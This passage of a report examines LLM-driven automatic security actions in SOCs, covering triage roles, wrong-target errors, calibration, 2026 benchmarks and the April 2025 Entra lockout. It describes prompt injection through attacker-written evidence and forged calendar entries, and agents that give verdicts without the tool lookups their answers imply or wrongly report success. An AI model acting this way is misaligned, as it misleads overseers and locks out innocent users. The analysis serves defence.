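# Automatic security actions based on language-model output: risks and safeguards for account and cross-system decisions

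## What it means to let a language model trigger a security action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides this work into three phases: detection, analysis and response. Software has long done much of the detection, because no team could read the logs by hand, and some of the response, while people did most of the analysis. Large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large bodies of text to interpret and produce language, now do part of that analysis. Some products then take an automatic action, which is a change to a live system triggered by a model's output without a person deciding on that case.

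### One alert, from detection to response

Suppose an accountant in Frankfurt signs in to her company email at 9:00. At 9:50, someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo with the right password.

Both sign-ins pass through the company's identity provider, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta that checks sign-ins and issues access to many applications. The identity provider logs the time and place of each sign-in, and a detection rule runs over the log. One such rule is *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* from Elastic, a company that makes security-monitoring software. It fires when one user signs in successfully from two places at least 500 km apart within 90 minutes, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. The accountant's sign-ins trigger the rule because Frankfurt and São Paulo are roughly 9,800 km apart, and the accountant would have had to travel between them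 at nearly 12,000 km/h.

Elastic notes that the sign-in pattern fits both an attacker using a stolen account and a user on a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from the network's exit location. Microsoft offers a more refined detection called atypical travel, which ignores obvious VPNs and places that colleagues regularly sign in from. It needs 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes sooner, to learn a new user's behavior. Even then, Microsoft says only that the result "might indicate" a second person using the same credentials.

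An analyst then decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is, a step SOCs call triage. The analyst checks whether the accountant is travelling, whether the São Paulo address belongs to a VPN, and whether anything odd has happened in the account since 9:50, such as someone setting up a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address.

If the analyst concludes that someone has stolen the account, changing the password may not lock the thief out. When a user signs in, the identity provider opens a session and issues tokens, which the browser or app then presents in place of the password. A refresh token obtains new tokens when the old ones expire, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. The documentation of Expel, a security company, therefore lists three separate calls to Microsoft's systems: disabling the account, revoking its sign-in sessions and revoking its refresh tokens.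 A SOC can combine these calls into a playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps that software runs when set conditions are met.

If the account belongs to the payroll software instead of the accountant, the same alert and playbook lead to a very different result. An account that software uses is called a service account, and suspending it can stop a business process, in this case everybody's pay.

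### Four roles for a model

A model can enter this sequence in four places.

| Role | Output on the Frankfurt alert | When an automatic action results |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | "Two sign-ins 50 minutes apart, no VPN on record, new forwarding rule" | Only if software acts on something in the summary |
| Giving a verdict | "Malicious, high confidence" | If a playbook starts on that verdict |
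| Recommending a response | "Revoke sessions, disable account" | If software carries out the recommendation and nobody approves it |
| Executing the response | A command to the identity provider | At once, unless a person must approve the command |

Having a model summarise an incident is mostly harmless, but anyone who makes a decision from the summary relies on what it includes. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested such summaries with 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents. In 211 side-by-side comparisons, the analysts faulted the model's unaided summary for missing important details in 35% of cases and for factual errors in 42%. After an analyst had edited the model's summaries, reviewers preferred them to the purely human versions in 77% of comparisons. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024,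 so the error rates are now out of date.

Verdicts are further along as products. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges whether an alert is malicious or a false alarm "without requiring step-by-step human input", and records its reasons. Microsoft extended it from phishing to identity and cloud alerts (Microsoft, 2026). A verdict alone doesn't change the accountant's access, but the agent also resolves false alarms, according to Microsoft's marketplace listing, which changes a record in the SOC's queue. If it wrongly resolves the São Paulo alert, the thief keeps the mailbox and perhaps no analyst ever opens the case.

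A language model's role in a security action is easiest to miss when its verdict triggers a playbook. If the playbook disables an account whenever the verdict is malicious and confidence is high, the model's output is what disables the account, even though the team can truthfully say that the model only classifies alerts and a well-tested playbook does the rest. The playbook's steps are fixed, but whether they run depends on the model. A manager's earlier approval of the playbook doesn't change this, because the manager approved a general rule and nobody decided whether to disable that particular account.

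SentinelOne, a security vendor, sells two ways to act on a language model's output, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026). Its workflows can pull the model's verdict and evidence into ordinary automation logic, or they can use "LLM Actions", which reason over the findings and call the next step themselves. A team using the first method can list in advance every action that might follow from a verdict, but with the second it can do so only if it limits which steps the model may call.

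### Identity actions and cross-domain actions

Two kinds of automatic action need names of their own, because mistakes in them are hard to contain.

An identity action changes who can sign in or what they may do. It can remove access, as when the accountant's account is disabled, or grant it, as when a model that handles access requests makes a contractor a database administrator. Actions that grant access are easy to forget in a discussion of attacks and lockouts.

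A cross-domain action takes effect in more than one separately controlled security system (accounts, devices, email, cloud), or uses evidence from one to act in another. One example is suspending an account at the identity provider because the email system found a phishing message. Another is a single response that disables a user's account and disconnects their laptop from the network. In defence networks, "cross-domain" instead refers to transfers of data between classification levels.

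Many real responses are both at once, and some have run unattended for years. In 2024 Microsoft documented a feature called attack disruption, which automatically suspends compromised accounts and isolates devices. Microsoft has since added, in preview, actions in Okta and Amazon's cloud, AWS. Its documentation does not attribute these decisions to a language model. Automatic action on accounts is therefore not new, so this section explains what changes when a language model makes the decision.

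### What a model adds to older automation, and what it takes away

The Elastic rule is easy to test because the same input always gives the same result. Two sign-ins 499 km apart, for example, will never trigger it. Before letting a playbook act on the rule, a team can run it on last year's log and count the people it would have flagged. But the rule uses only times and distances, so it can't tell a thief from someone using a VPN. Playbooks have a similar weakness. According to Help Net Security, SentinelOne calls them fixed decision trees that fail when events don't follow the expected sequence. The criticism is fair, although SentinelOne sells the alternative.

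A model can read free text that is relevant to the alert, such as a calendar entry showing the accountant's flight to Brazil or a help-desk ticket mentioning that her phone disappeared at an airport. A distance rule cannot use this information. A model can also assess combinations of events that no rule's author foresaw, such as a sign-in from a hotel network on the accountant's own laptop, followed by a new forwarding rule.

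In exchange, the team gives up fixed behaviour. Vinay (2025) surveys security systems built on language models in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* and describes poor reproducibility in the simplest ones, where a small change in the prompt can produce a very different output. Letting the model query logs and other tools helps because it can check an assumption against data. It also creates a new way to fail, in which an early wrong hypothesis shapes the next query and the result then seems to support it.

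Newer designs require every tool call to follow a fixed format, called a schema, and reject any call that doesn't. This restores some predictability, but as Vinay points out, a schema controls the form of a call, not whether it makes sense. The model can still issue a valid command to disable an account that hasn't been stolen.

A team can still usefully test a language model by running it over last year's alerts, just as it would test a rule. This gives the team an error rate for those alerts, but rewording the prompt or switching to a new model version may change that rate.

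### What SOC practitioners make of it

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of how SOC staff see this trade-off. It draws on interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with some hands-on experience of LLMs. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own side's systems to find weak spots) and six managers or chief information security officers. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, each participant brainstormed possible uses for LLMs, placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility, drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow with an LLM in it, and then had to argue against their own design. Finally, participants rated five risks specific to LLMs.

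The interviews identified 15 uses for language models in six groups: security engineering, incident detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge. Writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (published information about attackers and their methods) were rated both useful and feasible. Having a model detect anomalies in logs on its own was rated poorly for feasibility. One red teamer objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", and a security chief pointed to the volume of millions of log entries a day.

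Overall, the study found that practitioners see incident analysis, which includes triage, as not yet feasible. Yet participants considered a triage tool feasible and valuable, especially one that compares a new alert with past cases. None of them had such a tool that drew on historical data, and a majority wanted it to assist analysts rather than replace them. An analyst who had tried LLM triage found the output too generic for customers' particular systems. Another participant's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, which was a reasonable guess from the traffic alone.

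The group disagreed about letting a language model carry out responses, including about how much a wrongly locked account matters. One participant, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, reported already having an LLM-based application in production that triages "impossible traveler" alerts like the Frankfurt one. Thurner and colleagues do not report that the application locks accounts.

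Participants mostly blamed poor output on their own SOCs, whose tools don't connect well enough to give a model the context it needs. They also recommended safeguards they didn't have. Nearly everyone brought up retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant records and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one person used it. Participants rated over-reliance on the model as the highest risk. Many still wanted to adopt LLMs because they expected competitors and attackers to do so.

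These findings are participants' perceptions. Thurner and colleagues did not measure what any model could do, and they warn that security experts may misjudge why a model fails. Most participants worked in Western Europe, and people who volunteer for a study about LLMs are probably more interested in them than their colleagues are. The paper also reports most findings as "many" or "a majority", without counts. The interviews span more than a year in which the models changed considerably, so the first and last participants were not judging the same technology. The preference for assistance over automation seems solid for this group, but the feasibility ratings will become outdated sooner.

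### How far products already act unattended

Vendors have gone further than most of those practitioners wanted. In March 2026 Pondurance, which runs security monitoring for mid-sized organisations, announced a service that acts by itself when it finds a compromised Microsoft 365 account with high confidence. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026) lists the steps: end all of the user's sessions, revoke the tokens, force the user to set up multi-factor authentication again where policy permits, and in riskier cases restrict or suspend the account "pending analyst review", so that an analyst reviews the action only after it takes effect. Pondurance calls the system agentic AI but also says that it relies on threat intelligence and detection algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the decision a language model makes.

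Blackpoint Cyber (2026) followed in July with an agent that contains Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best. The company calls it the first generally available autonomous response capability, but that claim seems to conflict with Pondurance's announcement, and even more with Microsoft's older feature. The agent handles impossible travel, among other threats, according to Fairfield (2026) in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*, so it could act on the accountant's alert before an analyst had finished reading it. Blackpoint says it trained the agent on years of its own analysts' decisions, but does not say whether the deciding model is an LLM.

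SentinelOne makes the language model's role explicit. The company reported in August that its AI conducts more than 8,500 investigations of critical alerts a day. It expected the workflow features that turn verdicts into actions to be generally available later that quarter. Customers choose where the system acts alone and where it waits for approval.

In November, Microsoft set a similar limit in Perception, a platform of security agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that Perception's playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets the customer's conditions, but that teams must approve "high-impact actions". Security teams also decide which actions need approval, so the limit depends largely on the customer.

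These descriptions come from the vendors themselves, and the numbers in them measure speed and volume. Neither Blackpoint nor SentinelOne says in its announcement what share of unattended actions affected legitimate users.

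## How a model's output leads to a wrong action

An automatic action can go wrong in four ways. The model may misjudge an alert because it lacks a fact that an employee would know. It may order the right response for the wrong account or device. An attacker may have written part of the evidence. Or the model may judge the alert correctly but choose a response that affects too many people. In all four cases, the system that carries out the action can record a success because the command was valid and ran.

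### A wrong verdict from missing context

In the simplest case, the model lacks information it needs to interpret an event. One practitioner's model mistook nightly backups for data theft, and it could have distinguished the two only if it had the backup schedule. That schedule may be recorded in the backup software or only remembered by an administrator, so the model can't get it by reasoning better.

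*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a controlled test of five models. Given computer logs of attacks and of ordinary activity, the models frequently reported the ordinary activity as an attack. The models' explanations suggest that they were reacting to unusual file or process names and to high volumes of activity, although a routine backup also moves a lot of data.

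Context can also get lost inside the system. In the workflow described in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), one call to a model chooses log queries, another summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict based only on that summary, so anything the summary omits can't affect the verdict. The workflow was still significantly more accurate than the same models without it, which fits the idea that missing evidence causes many wrong verdicts. However, the test used only one invented alert, which read "Suspicious behaviour", and two half-hour sets of logs, one with an attack and one without.

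Sometimes a model reaches a verdict without fetching the evidence available to it. Elastic has a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) for models that work as security agents, choosing and calling tools themselves. Some models in the benchmark declared a file malicious or harmless without querying VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. Their final answers read exactly like ones based on a real lookup, so a reviewer can detect the missing lookup only by checking the record of tool calls.

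When missing context leads to a wrong lockout, the action log still shows the intended account, a valid command and a plausible reason. The error is discovered when the locked-out employee calls the help desk. When a real attack is closed as a false alarm, there is no such call. That may be why the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed said their worry shifted from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegated more to models.

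### The right action on the wrong target

The model may correctly decide to disable the Frankfurt accountant's account but put a colleague's user ID in the command. In this error, called identifier substitution, a model replaces one valid name, hash or account ID with another. Hogkinson explains in *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, an article for the security-software maker Splunk, that the error is hard to notice because the system accepts a valid ID, whereas an invented one usually causes an error because no such account exists. In his example, a playbook disconnects a clean laptop while the infected one stays on the network, and the dashboard shows a completed response.

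A wrong ID can enter the command when the model copies it, when a lookup returns the wrong record, or when software passes the finished command along. Hogkinson, a security researcher at Cisco, gives no figure for how often this happens, but other researchers have measured parts of the problem.

**Copying.** A language model can miscopy a random string because it writes text in short pieces called tokens, choosing each as a likely continuation of what came before. Grammar and meaning guide those choices in a sentence, but not in a random string. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to copy long decimal numbers into a program. With 100 numbers, 44% of runs in one batch and 39% in another were perfect, but no run with 300 or 500 numbers was.

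Some of that decline is expected because a longer list gives the model more chances to make an error. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, it copies *N* items without an error with probability *q*^*N*. At *q* = 0.999, that gives 90% for 100 items and 61% for 500. The measured decline was much steeper, so accuracy per item must have fallen as the lists grew. But many of the failures were omissions, where the model stopped early or wrote none of the numbers, and one model (gpt-oss-120b) made no mistakes with 100 numbers.

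Stronger models also make copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 97% of code passages exactly but only 56% of contract passages. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) conjectures that such errors arise because models mix two methods, one that tracks the position in the text and one that finds the last few tokens in the original and continues from there. The second method goes wrong when the same fragments keep recurring, as they do in an alert that lists fifty laptops whose names follow one pattern.

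None of these studies tested the case that matters most here, copying one account ID from one alert into one command. That task is far shorter, so error rates from lists of 300 numbers should not be applied to it. The damage from a copying error also depends on the kind of identifier. An error in a 64-character file hash will almost certainly match nothing, so the command fails, whereas an error in a device name like "WS-0417" may well direct the command at another laptop.

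An ID that matches nothing can still lead to a wrong action. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searched for an existing incident using the wrong ID format, found nothing, and created a new incident instead of updating the old one.

**Lookups.** Picking the wrong record looks like the bigger danger, and there are better measurements of it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) define this error as using the correct tool on the wrong target. They tested five models on 60 tasks such as "email Alex about the launch", each with several plausible targets. No run used the wrong tool, but the methods that acted directly chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. A benchmark that scores only the choice of tool would miss these errors. They picked the tasks for their ambiguity, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often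 the error happens in ordinary use.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in a simulated online shop where two customers had the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, the models changed that person's records in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without first questioning whether it was the right account. Two of the newest models still changed the wrong person's records in about one in five conversations.

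In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) saw one matching record and a count of two, and they always opened the other record rather than act on a guess. With the count removed, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A short proof shows that a better model can't fix this. If the tools return the same thing whether one record exists or two, no model can act less often when there are two until it asks someone. A shop's agent can ask the customer, but during an unattended lockout there is usually nobody to ask.

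It is less clear how common such lookups are. Of the general-purpose lookup tools in the sample that limit their results, about two in five do not indicate that more records exist. However, nearly all of them return at least ten records, so two employees with the same name would normally both appear.

A command can also change after the model has written it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. Its command-line tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences (special characters written with a backslash) or long text. Where backslashes changed, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. The study did not test security actions, but Windows account names often have a backslash between the domain and the user, so a response tool that works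 through a command line needs to be tested for this problem.

Reviewers can easily blame the wrong component for a failure. In one study, 95.1% of the failures were attributed to the model when judged from the agent's own record, although the delivery path had caused more than half of them. An investigator therefore needs both the command the model wrote and the command the system ran.

Checking afterwards often doesn't help either. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that created the wrong type of customer record in accounting software, opened the balance report, saw the expected $55,000 next to the expected name and concluded that it had succeeded. The same would happen with the accountant's colleague, because a check with the identity provider would confirm that the account the model disabled is disabled. Only comparing the ID in the original alert with the ID in the command reveals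 the error, and software can do that before the command runs.

### Evidence that an attacker wrote

In a prompt injection, an attacker changes what a model does by placing text in material the model reads. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to analyse as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. In a SOC, much of that material comes from outsiders, including emails, help-desk tickets written by anyone able to open one, and the parts of many log entries that record whatever a visitor's software sent. The impossible-travel rule was immune to prompt injection because it read only times and places.

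An attacker may want the model to classify a real intrusion as harmless or an innocent user as malicious. The second error can cause the defenders' own automation to lock out, for example, the administrator who would have responded to the attack. An attacker gains from that error only where the model's verdict triggers an action.

An attacker can mislead a model with false facts as well as with hidden instructions. A thief who controls the accountant's mailbox can probably also edit her calendar and add a flight to Brazil that explains the São Paulo sign-in. The model's reasoning would then be sensible but based on a forged fact, and a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing. The identity provider's sign-in log is much better evidence, because a thief with one employee's password normally can't rewrite it. A model's advantage over a rule comes from its ability to use free text,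 which is often what an attacker can change most easily.

Practitioners know about prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues had left it off their list of risks, but participants kept bringing it up. Few studies have measured it in alert investigation. Anand and colleagues say their benchmark does not include attacks designed to evade a model, so its scores only show how models perform against attackers who weren't trying to fool them.

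Afterwards, the planted text is among thousands of ordinary log entries, and the model's verdict comes with a reasonable-sounding explanation. To find the cause, the team needs the exact text the model read. If they kept only a summary, the planted passage may be gone.

### A correct verdict and too broad an action

A model can correctly conclude that someone has stolen the accountant's account and still choose the wrong response. Ending her sessions, revoking her tokens and disabling the account would deal with the theft. But the model could also block the São Paulo address for everybody, which would stop colleagues from signing in if the address belongs to a VPN they also use. Or it could force a password reset on the whole finance department two days before payday. Anyone who scores only the model's conclusion would mark all three responses as correct.

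This error can happen when a model groups alerts incorrectly. In another of Elastic's tests, each model receives about 95 alerts from eight separate intrusions on eight machines and has to sort them into attacks. Weaker models combine separate intrusions into one attack. If the response then covers every account in that attack, it affects people from an unrelated case. The same error can happen when the only available command works on a group, because the model can't limit it to one person.

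Responses can also be too narrow. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tend to apply the obvious first fix and rarely complete the rest. For the accountant, that would mean disabling the account without revoking the thief's tokens.

Of the four errors, excessive scope is the easiest to find in a log, as long as the log lists every account that the action changed. A reviewer can then count the accounts and see, for example, that the action changed forty when only one was stolen. This isn't possible if the log records only "playbook completed".

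### Why stated confidence is not a probability

Teams often try to prevent these errors by letting a playbook run only when the model reports high confidence. But the model generates "95% confident" like any other text, and the figure can be treated as a probability only after someone checks it against outcomes, a process called calibration. If a team checks 200 past verdicts that the model marked 95% and finds that 150 were right, the label corresponds to a 75% chance of being right.

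*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, an analysis by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, warns that models often sound confident while judging risk badly. It cites CTIBench, a test built mostly on 2024 data, in which models systematically misjudged the severity of software flaws. Such errors don't cancel out over many alerts, as random errors partly would.

Even a tested accuracy figure holds only for alerts with a similar share of real attacks. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigation agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 alerts, of which 475 were real attacks. The agent flagged 461 of the attacks and 85 of the 319 false alarms, so a "malicious" verdict was right 84% of the time. If only 100 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, the same agent with the same error rates would flag 97 attacks and about 240 false alarms, and a "malicious" verdict would be right only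 29% of the time. The figure drops because most of the alerts are now false alarms, which the agent misjudges more often than real attacks.

The same alert can also produce different verdicts on different runs, because models normally pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature can reduce the randomness, but as Anand and colleagues note, GPT-5 doesn't let users change it. For *Measuring LLM Consistency* (2026), Fingerbank sent models identical data about a device 10 times and asked them to identify it. Claude Opus 4.6 never varied, while Grok 4.3 had an inconsistency rate of 18%. This is a vendor's own test, and it measures only consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer all 10 times would get a perfect score.

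Begimher and colleagues ran their benchmark 10 times and found that overall scores had a standard deviation of only 1 to 3 percentage points. The verdict on an individual alert may still change from run to run, even if the overall score stays the same. A team investigating a wrong lockout therefore needs a saved copy of the original output, because a rerun may give the right verdict instead of reproducing the mistake.

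Running the model several times before acting can help, because disagreement between the verdicts is a good reason to stop. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. If the input leaves out the backup schedule, for example, every run lacks that information and can make the same mistake.

### What the 2026 tests found

Four recent tests cover alert investigation or incident response.

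| Test | Task | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues (2026) | Triage alerts and trace attacks in computer logs, 51 scenarios | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | No model best throughout; many false alarms |
| SIR-Bench, by Begimher and colleagues (April 2026) | Investigate 794 cloud alerts | Amazon's own agent | 97.1% of attacks caught, 73.4% of false alarms rejected |
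| SecRespond, by Wang and colleagues (July 2026) | Investigate 10 hacked cloud servers and plan the repair | 23 models | Best score 72.4%, by Claude Opus 4.7; no server fully solved |
| Elastic's benchmark (continuously updated) | 21 requests from an analyst, with working tools | More than two dozen models | Ranking changes with the task |

In AuditBench's triage test on logs from a public dataset made by DARPA, the US defence research agency, all five models caught all five attacks, but their false-alarm rates differed widely. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks of log, or 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, or 80%. The benchmark counts an attack as caught if the model flags any one chunk, and the ten harmless scenarios averaged about 14 chunks each. Under the same rule, an 8% rate would make roughly 70% of the harmless scenarios look like attacks if false flags fell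 at random. False flags probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower.

Good results on one set of logs didn't carry over to another. Llama 4 Maverick made no triage errors on the logs that Anand and colleagues made in their own lab, but it flagged 17% of the harmless chunks from DARPA. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, and changing the prompt helped some models and hurt others. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are already out of date, but the warning that a model's performance may not carry over to a new environment should stay relevant for longer.

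SIR-Bench is closer to real SOC work because its agent has to decide what to look up. The benchmark replays 129 patterns from real incidents, with variations, in working cloud accounts. Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those ranges come from general operational data, not from the benchmark's 794 cases. The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it rejected only 48% of false alarms. It also had the least evidence for these alerts, because cloud logs contain little about what happens inside a machine.

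How the agent compares with human analysts depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted. The benchmark's combined score weights caught attacks nine times as heavily as rejected false alarms, partly because a false alarm "causes no direct security harm". That is true when an analyst reads the verdict, but if a playbook acts on it, the 85 false alarms become 85 wrong lockouts or disconnected machines. With the original weights, the agent scores 0.94 and the human analysts about 0.86. The agent loses that lead if the weights are reversed, so that a wrong action counts nine times as much as a missed attack. It then scores 0.75, against about 0.76 for the middle of the human range, though the human figures are too rough to show which is better.

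SecRespond is the only one of the four that grades a full response plan. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into cloud servers with real attacks and gave each model a frozen copy of the disk, the alerts and the scan results. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. On average, models identified 75.4% of intrusion items but only 58.8% of items about persistence, the hidden changes that let an attacker return. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the best achievable score is probably now above 72.4%.

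Elastic's benchmark has the most useful scoring rule, which limits an answer to 6 out of 10 if the model didn't make the necessary tool calls, even if the answer is correct. Graders don't see the model names. The main limitation is that all 21 requests concern one real intrusion, so the benchmark is better at identifying models that fail to respond to an attack than models that respond when there is none.

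### What the tests leave out

SentinelLABS argues that tests like these measure little of what real SOC work involves. It reviewed four older benchmarks from Microsoft, Meta and the Rochester Institute of Technology. In 2025 the best model on Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench scored 0.368 out of a possible 1, and models on Meta's CyberSOCEval answered between 43% and 53% of the threat-intelligence questions correctly. But SentinelLABS objects mainly that the tests supply the questions and, in most cases, the evidence, while an analyst spends much of the day deciding what to ask and which evidence to use, with other alerts waiting. None of the four benchmarks measured how long it took to detect or contain an attack. Wrong answers had no consequences, and language models wrote or graded part of every test.

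The newer tests address some of this criticism. AuditBench grades verdicts automatically against known labels, without a model as judge. The agents in SIR-Bench and SecRespond have to find evidence themselves. SecRespond still uses language models for grading, but it uses three to limit the bias of any one. All four tests still give the model a prepared case, with no queue and no colleagues, so that part of the criticism still applies.

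The complaint that wrong answers have no consequences in testing matters most for automatic action, and the newer tests have barely addressed it. None of the four measures the harm of a wrong action, and no innocent person can lose access to anything in any of them. AuditBench and SIR-Bench stop at the findings and the verdict. SecRespond stops at a written plan, and its disk copies are read-only. Elastic's tools act on live systems, but only to open a case and create a chat channel.

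Researchers outside security have measured such harm. Zhao and colleagues counted changes to the wrong customer's records in their shop experiment. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate a simulated set of everyday apps. Sometimes a program fails after some of its changes have taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and carries on. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 ended in lasting damage (a weighted estimate of 24.6%). A rule for detecting repeated commands found only 41% of the harm.

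A security version would need a simulated company with both innocent employees and attackers. The model's lockouts would have to take effect in the simulation, so that testers could measure how many employees lost access and for how long, and check whether payroll still ran.

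## Why errors on accounts and across systems do more damage

Wrongly disabling an account does more damage than wrongly quarantining a file, because the user loses access to everything the account opens rather than to one file. If the same automatic response also changed a laptop and a cloud service, three teams may have to repair the damage. Errors on accounts can also spread widely, as two large incidents show. In April 2025, a false alarm at Microsoft locked people out of their accounts at many organisations. In April and May 2026, an AI assistant at Meta let strangers reset the passwords of thousands of Instagram users.

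### What depends on one account

If a playbook disables the Frankfurt accountant's account, she loses email, chat, the accounting software and the expenses system at once, usually without an explanation. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes this from the user's side. Its author, an administrator, found that he couldn't sign in to Teams, Microsoft's chat program. He found the reason in the identity provider's sign-in log, which most employees can't open.

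Other people may depend on the account too. The investigation guide for Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected*, a rule that looks for waves of lockouts, lists three kinds of high-value account to check for: administrators, shared inboxes and service principals (the identities under which applications sign in to Microsoft's cloud). Locking a shared inbox stops a whole team from answering its mail. If payroll software signs in only once a month, nobody may notice that its account is locked until the next run is due. The payroll department then has to deal with the error, with nothing to connect it to a security action weeks earlier.

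The command to disable an account looks the same in all these cases, but its reach differs. Reach is the number of people, accounts and systems that an action affects if it is wrong. A model can't work out the reach from the alert, and often can't from the account's name either.

Mistakenly locking administrators' accounts is especially damaging because reversing the mistake requires administrator rights. If an action locks out every administrator, nobody can undo it, so organisations keep an emergency access account, an administrator account that automatic rules don't touch.

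The likelihood of such a total lockout depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a company has five administrators, and a detection wrongly locks any given account 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are locked out at once is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But if the errors come from one false signal that hits every account together, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of wrong lockouts is the same in both cases, so a team that measures only the error rate per account can't tell whether its errors are independent.

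### Wrong denials and wrong grants

When a system wrongly denies access, the locked-out user complains, so the error is easier to discover than a wrong grant, which an attacker will not report.

Attackers also use the time to make their access permanent. KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* reports on a campaign, researched by the security company Huntress, that left rogue Windows devices registered in Entra ID. Huntress counted 468 such registrations at 305 organisations in November 2026 alone. Each device lets the attacker back in even after the user's password changes. Those attackers got in by deceiving people, but a thief who got in through a model's mistake could also register a device.

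A wrong grant therefore takes more work to repair than a wrong denial. An administrator can reverse a wrong denial by restoring access, though the lost time can't be recovered. After a wrong grant, someone has to remove the access and then find out everything that was done through the account while the attacker held it, including which devices were registered, which mail was forwarded, and which other accounts were changed. Even then, the attacker still knows the contents of any messages they read.

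Denials can still do harm. An hour without access may be a nuisance in an accounts department but dangerous in a hospital. Closing a real alert involves no security action, yet it can do more harm than either outage because it leaves a thief in place.

Some actions both deny and grant access. A password reset shuts out anyone who knew the old password and lets in whoever receives the reset link. It is normally a defensive step, but if the link goes to the wrong person, the reset gives that person the account and locks out its owner. Re-enabling a disabled account also grants access, so a team that treats every reversal as safe can let an attacker back in while trying to correct a false alarm.

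### A false signal on many accounts: Microsoft Entra, April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in an internal log, where it normally records only metadata about the tokens. It stopped the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Early the next morning, people began to lose access to their accounts.

The log published by Office 365 for IT Pros covers one tenant, an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud. At 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April, an internal Microsoft process installed an application called MACE Credential Revocation. At 05:01 the application invalidated the administrator's existing refresh tokens by moving forward the date from which his tokens counted as valid. Entra ID also added him to its list of risky users, with the reason "leaked credentials", and blocked him. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked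 credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) puts the start on the evening of 18 April, which is consistent with the log because 05:00 UTC was 10 p.m. on the US west coast.

Administrators quickly suspected MACE (Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange), a part of Entra ID that distributes warnings about leaked credentials. The application had appeared just before the flags. They had good reasons to think the warnings were false. One administrator, quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), had about half a dozen blocked users who had little in common. All of them used multi-factor authentication, and none had a risky sign-in. Other administrators reported that the passwords were unique to the flagged accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports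 that Entra ID even flagged people who signed in without a password.

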